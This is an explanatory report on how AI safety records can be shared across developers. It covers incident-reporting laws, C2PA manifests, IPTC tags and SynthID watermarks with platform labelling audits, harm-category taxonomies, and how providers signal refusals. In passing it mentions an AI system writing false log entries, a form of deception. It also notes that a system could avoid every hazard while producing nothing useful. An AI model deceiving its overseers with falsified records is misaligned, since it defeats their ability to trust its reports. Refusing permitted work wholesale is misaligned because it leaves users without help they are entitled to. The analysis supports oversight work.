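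Schwab and colleagues also found that none of the 20 jurisdictions has a body responsible for combining reports from different developers. If five companies' chatbots recommended the same dangerous dose, each company would at most report on its own product, and no authority would be responsible for noticing the pattern. A common format would make the five reports much easier to compare, but only if someone received all of them.

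### Several taxonomies and several laws

Sidhu and colleagues argue that several incident taxonomies can be useful side by side because they answer different questions, so these differences don't mean that every database should use the same categories. AIID hosts the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which records what a system was for, what technology it used and why it failed. It also hosts CSET's harm framework, which records what kind of harm occurred and whether it was tangible.

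For the death in Lyon, a GMF entry might list a chatbot that answers questions, a transformer neural network and a suspected cause, marked "potential" until someone confirms it. CSET's framework would list a tangible harm to physical health that has already occurred. An engineer looking for failures to fix would use the first entry, and an insurer estimating claims would use the second. One record can contain both entries, and both can be correct. AIID has deliberately not chosen a single taxonomy, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

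Using several taxonomies makes more work for editors, which may be one reason none covers all of AIID. Analysts can study trends only in the labelled entries, which may not be typical of the rest. Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on pre-transformer technologies would now put most incidents under "other".

Variety is much harder to justify in legal definitions. A database can give the death in Lyon two labels without contradiction, but a company has to know whether it must report the death, to whom and by when. Sidhu and colleagues therefore conclude that governments must eventually reconcile their definitions, even if taxonomies remain diverse.

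New York's adoption of California's definition shows that governments can share a definition, although a developer still has two deadlines to meet. Reconciling California's law with the EU's would be harder because they differ on whether a company must report deception that has harmed nobody. That is a political choice that a table of equivalent terms can't settle. Governments could still agree on a list of facts to record, such as when the company learned of the event, whether anyone died and whether the behaviour occurred in a test designed to provoke it. Each government could then apply its own definition to the same record. This would save developers some duplicate work, but the AI Office would receive a report of the false log entries only if EU law required one or the developer volunteered it.

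## Provenance metadata and watermarks for AI-generated content

A provenance record has to travel with a picture, video or sound clip to whoever sees it next, whereas an incident report goes to a regulator or database set up to receive it. The file often passes through a social network that has no contact with the company behind the generator. Developers mainly use three kinds of provenance mark: a signed record called a C2PA manifest, a simple metadata tag from the news industry, and an invisible watermark.

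### How a C2PA manifest works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It publishes an open specification for a signed record of a file's history. Engineers call the record a manifest, and the public name is Content Credentials. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded railway station. The process that C2PA (2025) describes then has five steps:

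1. The generator writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. Two are compulsory. One lists the actions that produced the file, here that an AI model created it. The other, the hard binding, contains a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents.
2. The generator ties the assertions together in a structure called a claim and signs it with a private key. A certificate identifies the signer.
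3. If the generator is online, it gets a time-stamp from a trusted authority. A manifest with no time-stamp becomes invalid when the certificate expires.
4. The generator embeds the manifest in the picture file or stores it elsewhere.
5. The recipient's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's trust list. It can then show the viewer a label.

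A valid manifest proves that a known signer made these statements and that nobody has since changed them or the picture, but not that the statements are true. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new manifest and lists the original as an "ingredient", so the file's history can grow into a tree of earlier files.

The hard binding makes tampering obvious, but ordinary processing also breaks it. Social networks usually shrink and compress uploaded pictures, so the hash no longer matches, even though viewers may notice no difference. A network could solve this by signing a new manifest that names the upload as the parent and records the resizing. According to C2PA, platforms that do not support the standard routinely remove or corrupt the manifest instead.

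### The IPTC tag

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news media, has a much simpler mark, a single metadata field called "Digital Source Type". IPTC recommends that image generators set this field to `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` in the file's XMP packet, a block of ordinary metadata.

The tag has no signature or hash. Anyone can add, change or delete it, and a reader cannot verify who wrote it. But it is easy to read, and stays readable after compression if the software copies the metadata into the new file.

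C2PA manifests use the same IPTC vocabulary. Two companies' generators can therefore write the same value with the same meaning but in different places, one in a signed manifest and the other in the XMP packet. A platform that checks only one of these places will miss the other company's mark.

### The SynthID watermark

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, puts the mark in the pixels themselves. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe a pair of functions that they train together. The encoder, f, takes a finished picture x and returns an almost identical one, f(x). The decoder, g, examines a picture and decides whether it contains the watermark. Training looks for the pair that minimises the average of

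ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here τ is a random everyday change, such as cropping or compression, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises a missed watermark (+1 means "marked") and the second penalises a false alarm. The condition on the right keeps d, the visible difference between the two pictures, below a small limit ε. Because the decoder is trained on altered pictures, it can usually find the watermark in a picture that a platform has compressed.

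The watermark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that might identify the model or company. A longer payload is harder to recover from a damaged picture and harder to hide, so a watermark holds far less information than a manifest.

Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, cites DeepMind's test results for the version of SynthID that partners use. That version detected 99.72% of watermarks under worst-case changes to the images and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images. The next best method detected 83.37%. Google tested its own product, and the figures may not apply to its public detector.

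| | C2PA manifest | IPTC tag | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Tool, time, edits, source files, signer | Type of source, such as an AI model | Presence of the mark, plus a short payload |
| After a platform re-encodes the file | Hash fails unless the platform signs a new manifest | Survives if the software copies it | Usually survives |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Lost | Often survives |
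| Who can read it | Anyone, using the public specification | Anyone | Only those with access to a SynthID detector |
| Forgery | Requires a trusted signing key | Easy | Difficult but possible |

A watermark can also help recover a lost manifest. In what C2PA calls a soft binding, the watermark contains an identifier that the recipient's software uses to look up a stored copy of the manifest. C2PA standardises the names of watermarking methods and the look-up request but lets companies choose the watermark itself. Recovery only works if someone has stored the manifest and the recipient can decode the watermark.

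### Tests on social platforms

In October 2025, reporters for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA manifest, and posted it on eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real. Its notice did not mention AI, and viewers had to click on the video's description to see it. All eight platforms removed the manifest, so nobody who downloaded the clip could check its origin.

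The result comes from a single video, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often platforms label AI content, but it shows that a common format does not ensure that platforms label it. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sat on C2PA's steering committee at the time.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test in 2025. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%.

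Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC's analysis explains many of the remaining gaps by comparing the marks each generator wrote with those each platform read.

| Platform | OpenAI: simpler C2PA manifest | Google: more complex C2PA manifest | Meta: IPTC tag | Share labelled |
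|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Pinterest | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| YouTube | Yes | Not stated | No | About 50% |
| TikTok | Not stated | Not stated | No | About 33% |
| Instagram | Apparently not | Apparently not | Some | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Pinterest could read C2PA manifests only from OpenAI. Google used a different version of the specification, with more complex assertions that Pinterest's software did not analyse. Companies that follow the same standard can therefore still be incompatible if one has not kept up with newer versions.

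### How much of the gap was due to format

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three generators, which would explain their 67% labelling rates if Indicator used equal numbers of items from each generator. IPTC's analysis does not give those numbers, but the results imply that they were about equal. LinkedIn labelled everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta, so Meta's items made up the other 33%. If Pinterest labelled everything from OpenAI and Meta and nothing from Google, Google's items also made up 33%, which leaves 34% for OpenAI.

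The split was therefore probably close to even, if Pinterest caught all of Meta's items and both platforms received the same mix. On those assumptions, formats that LinkedIn and Pinterest did not read explain the whole gap on both platforms. IPTC recommends that every generator write both a C2PA manifest and an ordinary IPTC tag. If all three generators had done so, both platforms could have labelled everything in the test without changing their software.

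If Instagram's 105 images were split evenly among Meta, OpenAI and Google, about 35 came from Meta's own generator. Instagram labelled 15 of these, or 43%, and missed the other 20 even though Meta wrote the tag and Instagram could read it. It apparently did not look for the marks on the 70 images from OpenAI and Google. If it had labelled 43% of those too, its total would have tripled to about 45, with more than half of the images still unlabelled.

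The same estimate is rougher for YouTube. OpenAI's items account for 34 of YouTube's 50 percentage points and Meta's for none, which leaves about 16 for Google's. That would mean YouTube labelled only about half of the items from the tools of its parent company, Google.

Indicator's 2025 audit found that TikTok labelled videos from its in-app tool but no other AI videos, and that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. A company can recognise its own output without an industry standard, so Google's and Meta's failures have other causes. One may be how the file reaches the platform, since Indicator found in 2026 that labelling depended on the device used for the upload.

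Platforms may also read a mark without showing it to anyone. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In such cases the platform has received and understood the mark, so the failure is at action, the last of the five steps a safety record must pass. Outsiders cannot easily tell this from a failure to read the mark, because either way the post has no label.

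### OpenAI's marks and Google's public detector

The marks have become more alike since the March audit. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had joined C2PA's conformance programme and would add SynthID, a competitor's watermark, to its images (OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026)). Companies in the programme must provide evidence that their products follow the specification, and C2PA publishes a list of those that pass. This should make OpenAI's manifests easier for platforms to trust, but it does not oblige platforms to read them.

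OpenAI extended SynthID to audio in July and began adding marks to text in the EU in October. Its public checker covers only OpenAI's content and looks for a manifest and a watermark separately. In OpenAI's sample response for developers, the manifest result includes the issuer, the model and the time of creation. If a user uploads a screenshot of a picture, the checker may find only the watermark and return less detail.

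Google opened its SynthID detector to the public in October 2026. Anyone who signs in can upload an image, video or audio file and check it for the watermark. Rijo reports that the detector covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) had also named Apple and ElevenLabs as SynthID partners, but neither was on the detector's list when it opened.

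A single detector that covers four companies improves interoperability. In 2025, a journalist with a suspicious picture would have had to find out which company might have made it and whether that company had a detector. At the time, OpenAI kept its detector for Sora videos internal, and Google's was not open to the public.

### The EU marking code

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as technically feasible. The duty began on August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2, according to DLA Piper (2026). Fines could reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026).

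The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out one way to comply. It asks for both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark in most images, audio and video, because no single technique meets all four requirements. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. Companies must also offer a detector, usually free of charge, and try to have their AI systems keep the metadata marks on any content that users upload for editing.

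IPTC (2026) concludes that only C2PA fits the code's description of the signed layer, although the code does not name it. An unsigned IPTC tag like the one Meta used in March would not be enough. The European Commission (2026) lists Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories. If Meta now writes C2PA manifests, LinkedIn may already be able to label Meta's images, and the table of writers and readers would be quite different. A new audit would have to confirm this.

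The code is much less settled on watermarks. There was no common standard for reading them when the code came out, so signatories only had to publish information on how to use their detectors. IPTC points out that someone checking a picture of unknown origin still has to try each company's system in turn. By February 2, 2027, signatories must adopt at least one of these solutions:

- a standard interface that sends a query to the right detectors and returns results that any checker can interpret
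- a signpost, meaning a publicly readable signal in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories and open to others
- another method that works about as well

With this choice, one company could add signposts while another only answers queries through the standard interface, and a fact-checker's software would have to support both. That is still easier than supporting dozens of separate detectors. The code also commits signatories to adopting better standards as they emerge.

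### Duties of platforms in the EU and California

Article 50 mostly applies to companies that make AI systems or use them to produce content. According to Garina, draft EU guidelines generally exclude platforms that merely host other people's content. The code encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata marks but does not require it. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) considers it unclear who would be liable if someone removed the marks from a deepfake and spread it online. The Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks.

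The EU's marking rules therefore address how marks are produced better than whether they survive being shared on a social network. In the Post's test, OpenAI had written a valid manifest, but the platforms removed it. The same could happen under Article 50, although a watermark in the video would probably survive.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, sets duties for both developers and platforms. From August 2, 2026, developers of large generators must put hidden marks in images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must check uploads for provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications, tell users when it shows that content is AI-generated, and let them inspect it. Where technically feasible, platforms must also avoid knowingly removing this data. The amended law sets the 2027 date for platforms, although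 the Post reported in 2025 that their duties would start in 2026.

The reference to widely adopted specifications favours open formats. A platform would probably have to read C2PA manifests but could ignore a proprietary watermark. If the manifest was lost before upload, for example because the user took a screenshot, the platform might have no duty to look for the surviving watermark.

### One company's detector or an open specification

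There are good technical reasons to use one watermark for many generators. Gowal and colleagues point out that separate watermarks require a checker to run many detectors, which takes more computation and produces more false alarms. Suppose a platform checks a million unmarked photographs. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them produces about 1,000 false alarms. With 20 such detectors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given photograph is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, so the platform wrongly flags nearly 20,000 photographs.

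Keeping the detector under one company's control also makes attacks harder. An attacker with unlimited access could alter a picture slightly, test it, and repeat until the watermark disappeared. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries as one defence. A public specification for reading the watermark would remove that protection.

However, everyone who relies on the detector then depends on Google's terms. Rijo reports daily limits and a ban on automated bulk checks, so a researcher could not use the website to estimate how much of a social network's content is AI-generated. The EU code requires signatories to give regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers free access with no limit on volume. Google has signed the code, so it presumably needs another way to give these groups access.

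Anyone can build a C2PA reader without asking permission and run it on any number of files without sending them to another company. The reader also shows who signed the manifest. But it doesn't help once a platform has stripped the manifest, as all eight platforms did in the Post's test.

Open formats are easier to read and interpret, but SynthID watermarks are more likely to stay attached to the content, so it is sensible that the EU code calls for both layers. A signpost could combine some of these advantages by letting anyone see which detector to use while keeping the detector itself secret. Under the code, such a solution must not weaken the other watermarks in the content.

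### Content from tools that mark nothing

Neither approach can identify AI-generated content that was never marked. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes that the makers of many image generators have little incentive to adopt such marks. People who want to deceive can choose one of these tools. Even a company that usually marks its content may leave some of it unmarked. In 2025, the Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor a C2PA manifest.

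This information is lost when the content is produced, so a common format cannot recover it. The loss also limits what can be concluded when a checker finds no mark. Google's and OpenAI's checkers both treat a missing mark as inconclusive, because the file may come from a tool they do not cover or may have lost its mark before it was checked.

Indicator's audits are also a favourable test for the platforms. The March audit used only tools from three large companies that had promised to mark their content. A platform that labelled every item in that test could still miss a large share of the AI-generated content its users see. Nobody knows how large that share is, because counting unmarked content would require a reliable general detector, which does not yet exist.

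## Harm categories and refusals

Provenance marks record where content came from. Other records cover what harm the content could do and whether an AI service declined to produce it. These other records belong to four layers that are easy to confuse because all four use words such as "violence" and "cyber".

A usage policy sets out what a company's customers may do with its models. A benchmark's hazard categories sort the prompts in a test and define which answers fail. A safety classifier is a program that reads prompts or answers and labels harmful content. A refusal signal is what a service sends to the customer's software when it declines a request. The table shows how each of the four applies to a request for a password-stealing program.

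| Layer | What it describes | The password-stealing request |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | What customers may do | Many companies' policies prohibit malware |
| Benchmark hazard | Which answers fail a test | AILuminate: non-violent crimes, which include hacking |
| Classifier label | What a piece of text contains | OpenAI: `illicit`; Microsoft: none of its four main harm categories |
| Refusal signal | What the service did | Anthropic: `refusal`, with the category `cyber` |

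*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) sorts 174 categories from 17 taxonomies by what each definition describes. Of these, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's situation, while 30 were too vague to classify. All 14 categories in Anthropic's usage policy concern intent, and all 14 in Meta's open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and 4, concern output. If someone asks for a bomb recipe and the model declines, the request breaks the policy but the answer fits no Llama Guard category. Counts of policy violations and counts of harmful answers can therefore differ widely even when both are accurate.

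### Three ordinary requests

AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, is an attempt at a common list of harm categories. It covers 12 hazards in three groups: physical, such as violent crimes; non-physical, such as hate; and contextual, which are harmful only in some settings. A company can leave out the two contextual hazards, sexual content and specialised advice, if they do not suit its product. The official test uses 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 per hazard, and gives a system one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. The grade does not measure usefulness. MLCommons acknowledges in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that a system could avoid all hazardous behaviour while producing nothing useful, though it considers this an outlier.

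Llama Guard uses the same 12 hazards and adds elections and code interpreter abuse. The large providers' own lists are quite different. OpenAI has 13 moderation labels, and Microsoft grades text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Google's *Safety settings* lists five adjustable filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks.

The next table classifies three requests using these lists. One person asks how much ibuprofen they can take with their blood-pressure tablets, another asks whether their landlord can keep the deposit, and a novelist wants a scene in which one man stabs another. The entries follow the written definitions, but a classifier might label the requests differently.

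| List | Medication dose | Legal advice | Stabbing in a novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Specialised advice; fails only without a disclaimer | The same | No violation, because stories may depict crimes |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Specialised advice | Specialised advice | None, unless the answer encourages real violence |
| OpenAI | None | None | `violence` or `violence/graphic` |
| Microsoft | None | None | Violence, low severity; higher if graphic |
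| Google | None | None | Possibly `dangerous_content` |

A company that used OpenAI's labels to count sensitive conversations would include the novelist's conversation and miss both requests for advice. If it used Llama Guard's categories instead, it would count both requests but not the novelist's conversation. No crosswalk can identify the requests for advice from OpenAI's labels, because OpenAI has no label for them.

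AILuminate and Llama Guard define even the label they share differently. AILuminate accepts an answer about ibuprofen if it warns the user to consult a professional. Llama Guard's definition, as Egal and Taskin reproduce it, covers any answer that contains specialised medical advice. An answer with that warning could therefore pass under AILuminate and fail under Llama Guard.

Grades are also hard to convert, because Microsoft grades how severe the content is, while Google grades how likely it is to be unsafe. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe. A "medium" from one company therefore can't be treated as a "medium" from the other. OpenAI's scores run from 0 to 1 and express the classifier's confidence, so they are closer to Google's grades.

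The defaults also differ: Microsoft blocks content of medium or high severity, whereas Google leaves its adjustable filters off for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Both would probably let through a mild version of the stabbing, Microsoft because it would rate the severity as low and Google because no adjustable filter is on. Customers can change these settings, so a refusal rate means little unless the settings are reported with it.

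### Counting refusals from three providers

When a program sends a request to an AI service, the reply includes an HTTP status code, such as 200 for success or 400 for a faulty request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal by one of the company's safety classifiers has code 200, like a normal answer. Google's current interface returns a 400 error instead. OpenAI has one signal for refusals that the model writes and another for responses that a filter cuts short.

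| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter stops the request before any answer | Code 200 and `stop_reason: "refusal"` | An error such as `cyber_policy` | Code 400 with `safety`, `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` or `blocklist` |
| A filter stops the answer partway | The same signal, after some text | An incomplete response with the reason `content_filter` | Code 400 with `safety`, and no text |
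| The model declines in its own words | Ordinary text | A `refusal` item, or ordinary text | Presumably ordinary text |

Suppose an application sends the same 1,000 requests to each provider. For each provider, a filter cuts off 20 answers and the model declines another 30 requests in its own words, so the true count of blocked or declined requests is 50. Suppose also that OpenAI's models put all 30 of their refusals in `refusal` items. The application's count depends on what its programmers look for.

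| Counting rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP errors | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Fields marked "refusal" | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| All filter signals, plus refusals in the text | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With either of the simpler rules, the three services appear to behave differently when they behave identically. To get the last row, the programmers have to write at least four things:

1. A rule for each provider that turns its various filter signals into one value, such as "stopped by a filter".
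2. A check on the wording of apparently successful answers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* confirms that the model's own refusals arrive as standard text.
3. A field that records whether any text arrived before the stop.
4. A separate count for blocked accounts. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity can cost a whole organisation its access if it does not give each user an identifier. One person's behaviour can then produce errors on everyone else's harmless requests.

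The wording check will make mistakes, and so will obvious substitutes such as a moderation model. OpenAI warns that its moderation model can flag a refusal for mentioning the harmful subject. A program that treated flagged answers as harmful could therefore count a refusal as a failure to refuse.

Interpreting one provider's blocks may also require several rules. Google's older interface reports blocks in fields called `blockReason` and `finishReason` instead of returning the newer error. For image models, Google may send only a number, such as 58061214, which the programmer has to look up to learn that the filter detected a child. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, returns a 400 error for a blocked prompt and the value `content_filter` for a blocked answer.

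### Distinctions that a refusal count loses

Software can't always detect whether a filter blocked a request or the model refused it. On a Microsoft forum, Yoshioka (2025) reported getting replies such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" after turning off the content filters. The replies had the status "incomplete", which a programmer might take to mean that a filter had blocked them. A support moderator thought the model itself had probably refused. The customer needs to know which it was, because changing a filter setting doesn't change the model's training.

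"Answered in part" covers several events. When a refusal interrupts an answer, Anthropic tells customers to discard the partial text, while Google does not return it. A model may also answer only part of a question, for instance by explaining how a lock works but not how to pick it. That reply ends normally, so it appears as a full answer in a simple count.

Anthropic can pass a declined request to another of its models. The final reply may then look like a success, with the refusal recorded only in a marker at the handover. Later requests in the conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour. If every turn from the third onward in a ten-turn conversation would trigger the classifier, the application would count one refusal with this routing and eight without it.

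The category given for a refusal does not always indicate a dangerous request. Of Anthropic's five named categories, one covers help with building competing AI models and another covers requests to reproduce a model's internal reasoning. A researcher measuring how often Claude declines dangerous requests should probably exclude both. A refusal in the `cyber` category does not prove bad intent, since Anthropic says harmless security work can trigger it.

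An absence of refusals may mean that no filter ran. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filtering system fails or takes too long, the request goes through unfiltered. The reply still has HTTP status code 200 and ends normally, with an error message in a separate field. An application that doesn't read this field will count the reply as safe.

Some refusals used to leave no record. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it passed some requests about AI development to a weaker model without telling the customer. After criticism in June 2026, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make these downgrades visible and return a reason through its API. Before that change, customers had no record of a downgrade to convert, because none was produced for them.

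A shared response format would reduce some of the programming needed. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification, requires fields for a response's status and the reason it is incomplete. Programmers would know where to find this information, but they would still need providers to use the same reasons and to report refusals that the model writes as ordinary text.

### The AIR 2024 comparison

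Harm categories differ partly because the policies behind them differ. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared 16 policies from nine AI companies with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. Researchers read every line by hand and grouped the risks into four levels of 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) used these categories to build a safety benchmark.

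Only four of the 45 third-level categories appeared in every set of company policies: harassment, other crimes, and two privacy categories. Policies that shared a category still differed in detail. Harassment had 11 subcategories, including bullying, threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private information), but no company's policy covered more than six.

Some rules differed by country. Only the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, prohibited disrupting social order, a category that includes subverting state authority. No company prohibited using AI to undermine workers' rights, although a US executive order listed this as a risk.

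The total of 314 categories is a poor measure of how many separate dangers there are, because 42% of them are combinations. Pairing each type of privacy violation with each type of data produced 72 categories, and pairing each type of discrimination with each protected characteristic produced 60. The policies are also out of date, since companies have revised theirs and the US government revoked the executive order in January 2025.

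### How often labels disagree

Developers who share a list of harm categories may still apply it differently. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used a language model to sort Reddit posts about AI harms into a taxonomy with 59 possible labels. Two researchers independently judged whether all, some or none of the labels on each of 60 posts were correct, and they agreed on 43 posts (71.7%). Incompatible formats cannot explain the 17 disagreements, because both researchers judged the same labels from the same taxonomy. The sample deliberately covered every label, including rare ones, so agreement on typical posts might be higher.

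Reference labels are also open to dispute. Developers test a safety classifier by comparing its decisions with a benchmark's labels, which they treat as correct. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined some of its classifier's apparent errors on five benchmarks and attributed a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably wrong reference labels. The researchers had an interest in that conclusion because it makes their classifier look better.

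The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares several classifiers on several benchmarks and finds that their safety policies are inconsistent, more so for prompts than for answers. This makes sense, because labeling a prompt requires guessing what the user wants, while labeling an answer only requires checking whether it contains dangerous instructions.

Researchers who combine datasets have to reconcile these differences. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged nine safety datasets into 15 categories. Because converting the old labels introduced mismatches and noise, the team had three language models relabel everything. All three agreed on 20,133 items, and further judges settled the rest. The team could relabel the items only because it had the original texts. Other researchers create new categories instead. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise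 language models, has 11 because its designers found existing taxonomies too detailed, incomplete or skewed towards subjects such as cyberattacks.

Direct comparisons of refusals are scarcer. In August 2026, Egal and Taskin sent five invented messages from children to six chatbots. All six refused when a child reported a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret. None of the 30 responses included the kind of open follow-up question that specialists recommend. Five messages are too few to estimate a refusal rate, and the researchers compared the chatbots' written responses, not the signals that their services return.

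None of these studies isolates the effect of incompatible labels. Two classifiers can disagree because of different definitions, different settings or mistakes. To separate these causes, one group of reviewers could label the same thousand messages under each company's written definitions. Differences between those sets of labels would come mainly from the definitions. Differences between a company's classifier and the reviewers' labels under that company's definitions would come from errors and settings.

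### A shared vocabulary without a shared rule

Companies have good reasons to keep different rules. A children's tutoring service may want to block a stabbing scene that a publisher of crime novels needs. Google gives the similar example of a video game whose developer accepts more content rated as dangerous. Laws differ too, and a common rule that included China's ban on subverting state authority would spread censorship to other countries.

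Two companies can describe a text in the same way and treat it differently. A tutoring service and a publisher could both record a scene as "violence, low severity", but only the tutoring service would block it. According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, its software can report the category and severity of content even where the customer has turned off blocking. If companies recorded these descriptions as well as their decisions, a researcher could compare their rules, which is impossible from the decisions alone.

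Labels work best across developers when they describe facts that people with different values can agree on, such as "contains medical advice" and "has a disclaimer". AILuminate's specialised-advice category combines these two facts into one rule, so a company that wants to allow medical advice without a disclaimer, or to ban all medical advice, cannot get the facts it needs from a pass or a fail.

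Companies that adopt a common list of harm categories can also adopt its omissions. Egal and Taskin found no category for a child who tells a chatbot that someone is hurting them. Microsoft's list puts both personal experiences of violence and mild violence in fiction under "low", so its software might label the child's message, but with the same label it gives fiction. If every company adopted that list, none of their records would distinguish the two.

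Egal and Taskin want the case to have a name so that companies can measure it, but they do not propose a detector. A sensitive detector would flag many ordinary complaints about parents, and notifying a parent could be dangerous if the parent is the abuser. They also argue that every classifier they audited exists to block, filter or refuse, and that these responses would make matters worse for the child. Their claim about what the classifiers are for is too strong, since OpenAI suggests using its labels to send a case to a human reviewer.

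Some products already use shared names for harm categories. Akka's *Hazard reference* describes a testing tool that attaches tags such as `ailuminate:violent_crimes` to its rules, alongside tags from a second taxonomy. The prefix lets another program identify which list the tag comes from. But Akka's description of non-violent crimes includes defamation, which was a separate hazard in AILuminate's first version, so these tags need a version number, as developers' risk levels do.

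Refusal signals are easier to standardise than harm categories because they involve fewer value judgements. Companies that disagree about violent fiction can still use the same format to record whether a refusal came from a filter or the model, whether any text reached the user and whether another model answered.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

Some classifiers don't use fixed lists of harm categories. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that take a policy written in ordinary language and the text to judge. The model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a decision. The tutoring service and the publisher could submit the same stabbing scene and get opposite decisions, each correct under its own policy. When a company changes its policy, it can edit the document instead of training a new classifier.

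A company that receives harmful prompts from a competitor can avoid the problem of incompatible labels by ignoring the competitor's labels and sorting the prompts under its own policy. *Triaging Threats* took a similar approach when it relabelled its nine datasets.

A model that reasons about every message is slower and more expensive to run than a small classifier, and OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. Policies in ordinary language are also ambiguous, so two models may apply the same sentence differently. A company would have to store the exact policy and model version with each decision to make it checkable.

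Relabelling also requires the original text, which the recipient may not have because of privacy rules or the provider's interface. An application has its users' prompts but does not receive the answers that Google blocks. A regulator that receives only monthly totals has no text to relabel, so it still depends on the categories each company chose.

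## Converters, crosswalks and shared identifiers

Organisations that keep their own formats can still exchange records if someone writes converters between the file formats and crosswalks between the categories. Both take work and can lose information that a single shared format would have kept.

### How many converters

Suppose n organisations each have their own format and want to read one another's records. They need a one-way converter from each format to every other, or n(n − 1) converters in total. If they choose a central format, each organisation needs only one converter into it and one out of it, or 2n in total.

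| Formats | Direct converters, n(n − 1) | Converters through a central format, 2n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 31 | 930 | 62 |

The last row uses 31, the number of reporting formats that feed the Every Eval Ever collection. A central format also makes maintenance easier. When one of the 31 organisations changes its format, someone has to repair two converters instead of the 60 that direct conversion would require. Every Eval Ever can work with only 31 converters in total, because its users analyse results in the central format and have little need to convert them back.

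Some converters are much harder to write than others. Batzner and colleagues' HELM converter has to combine four or five separate files, and their lm-eval converter has to get the model's name from a string of settings. Converters can also introduce errors. If an answer in an lm-eval log has no numerical score, the converter scores it 0 and marks it wrong, so an analyst could mistake a missing score for a failure by the model.

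### What a crosswalk loses

Suppose two fictional moderation services label the same 100 conversations.

| Content | Conversations | Service A's label | Service B's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violence | 30 | Violence | Real violence |
| Violence in fiction | 20 | Violence | Fictional violence |
| Medical advice | 30 | Medical advice | Specialised advice |
| Legal advice | 20 | Legal advice | Specialised advice |

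A crosswalk from A to B has to convert "Violence" to one of B's two labels for violence. The best choice is "Real violence", which is right for 30 of the 50 violent conversations. The 50 conversations about advice convert correctly, so the crosswalk gets 80 of 100 right. In the other direction, the best conversion for "Specialised advice" is "Medical advice", which again gives a total of 80. No better crosswalk exists in either direction, because the labels alone don't include the missing distinction.

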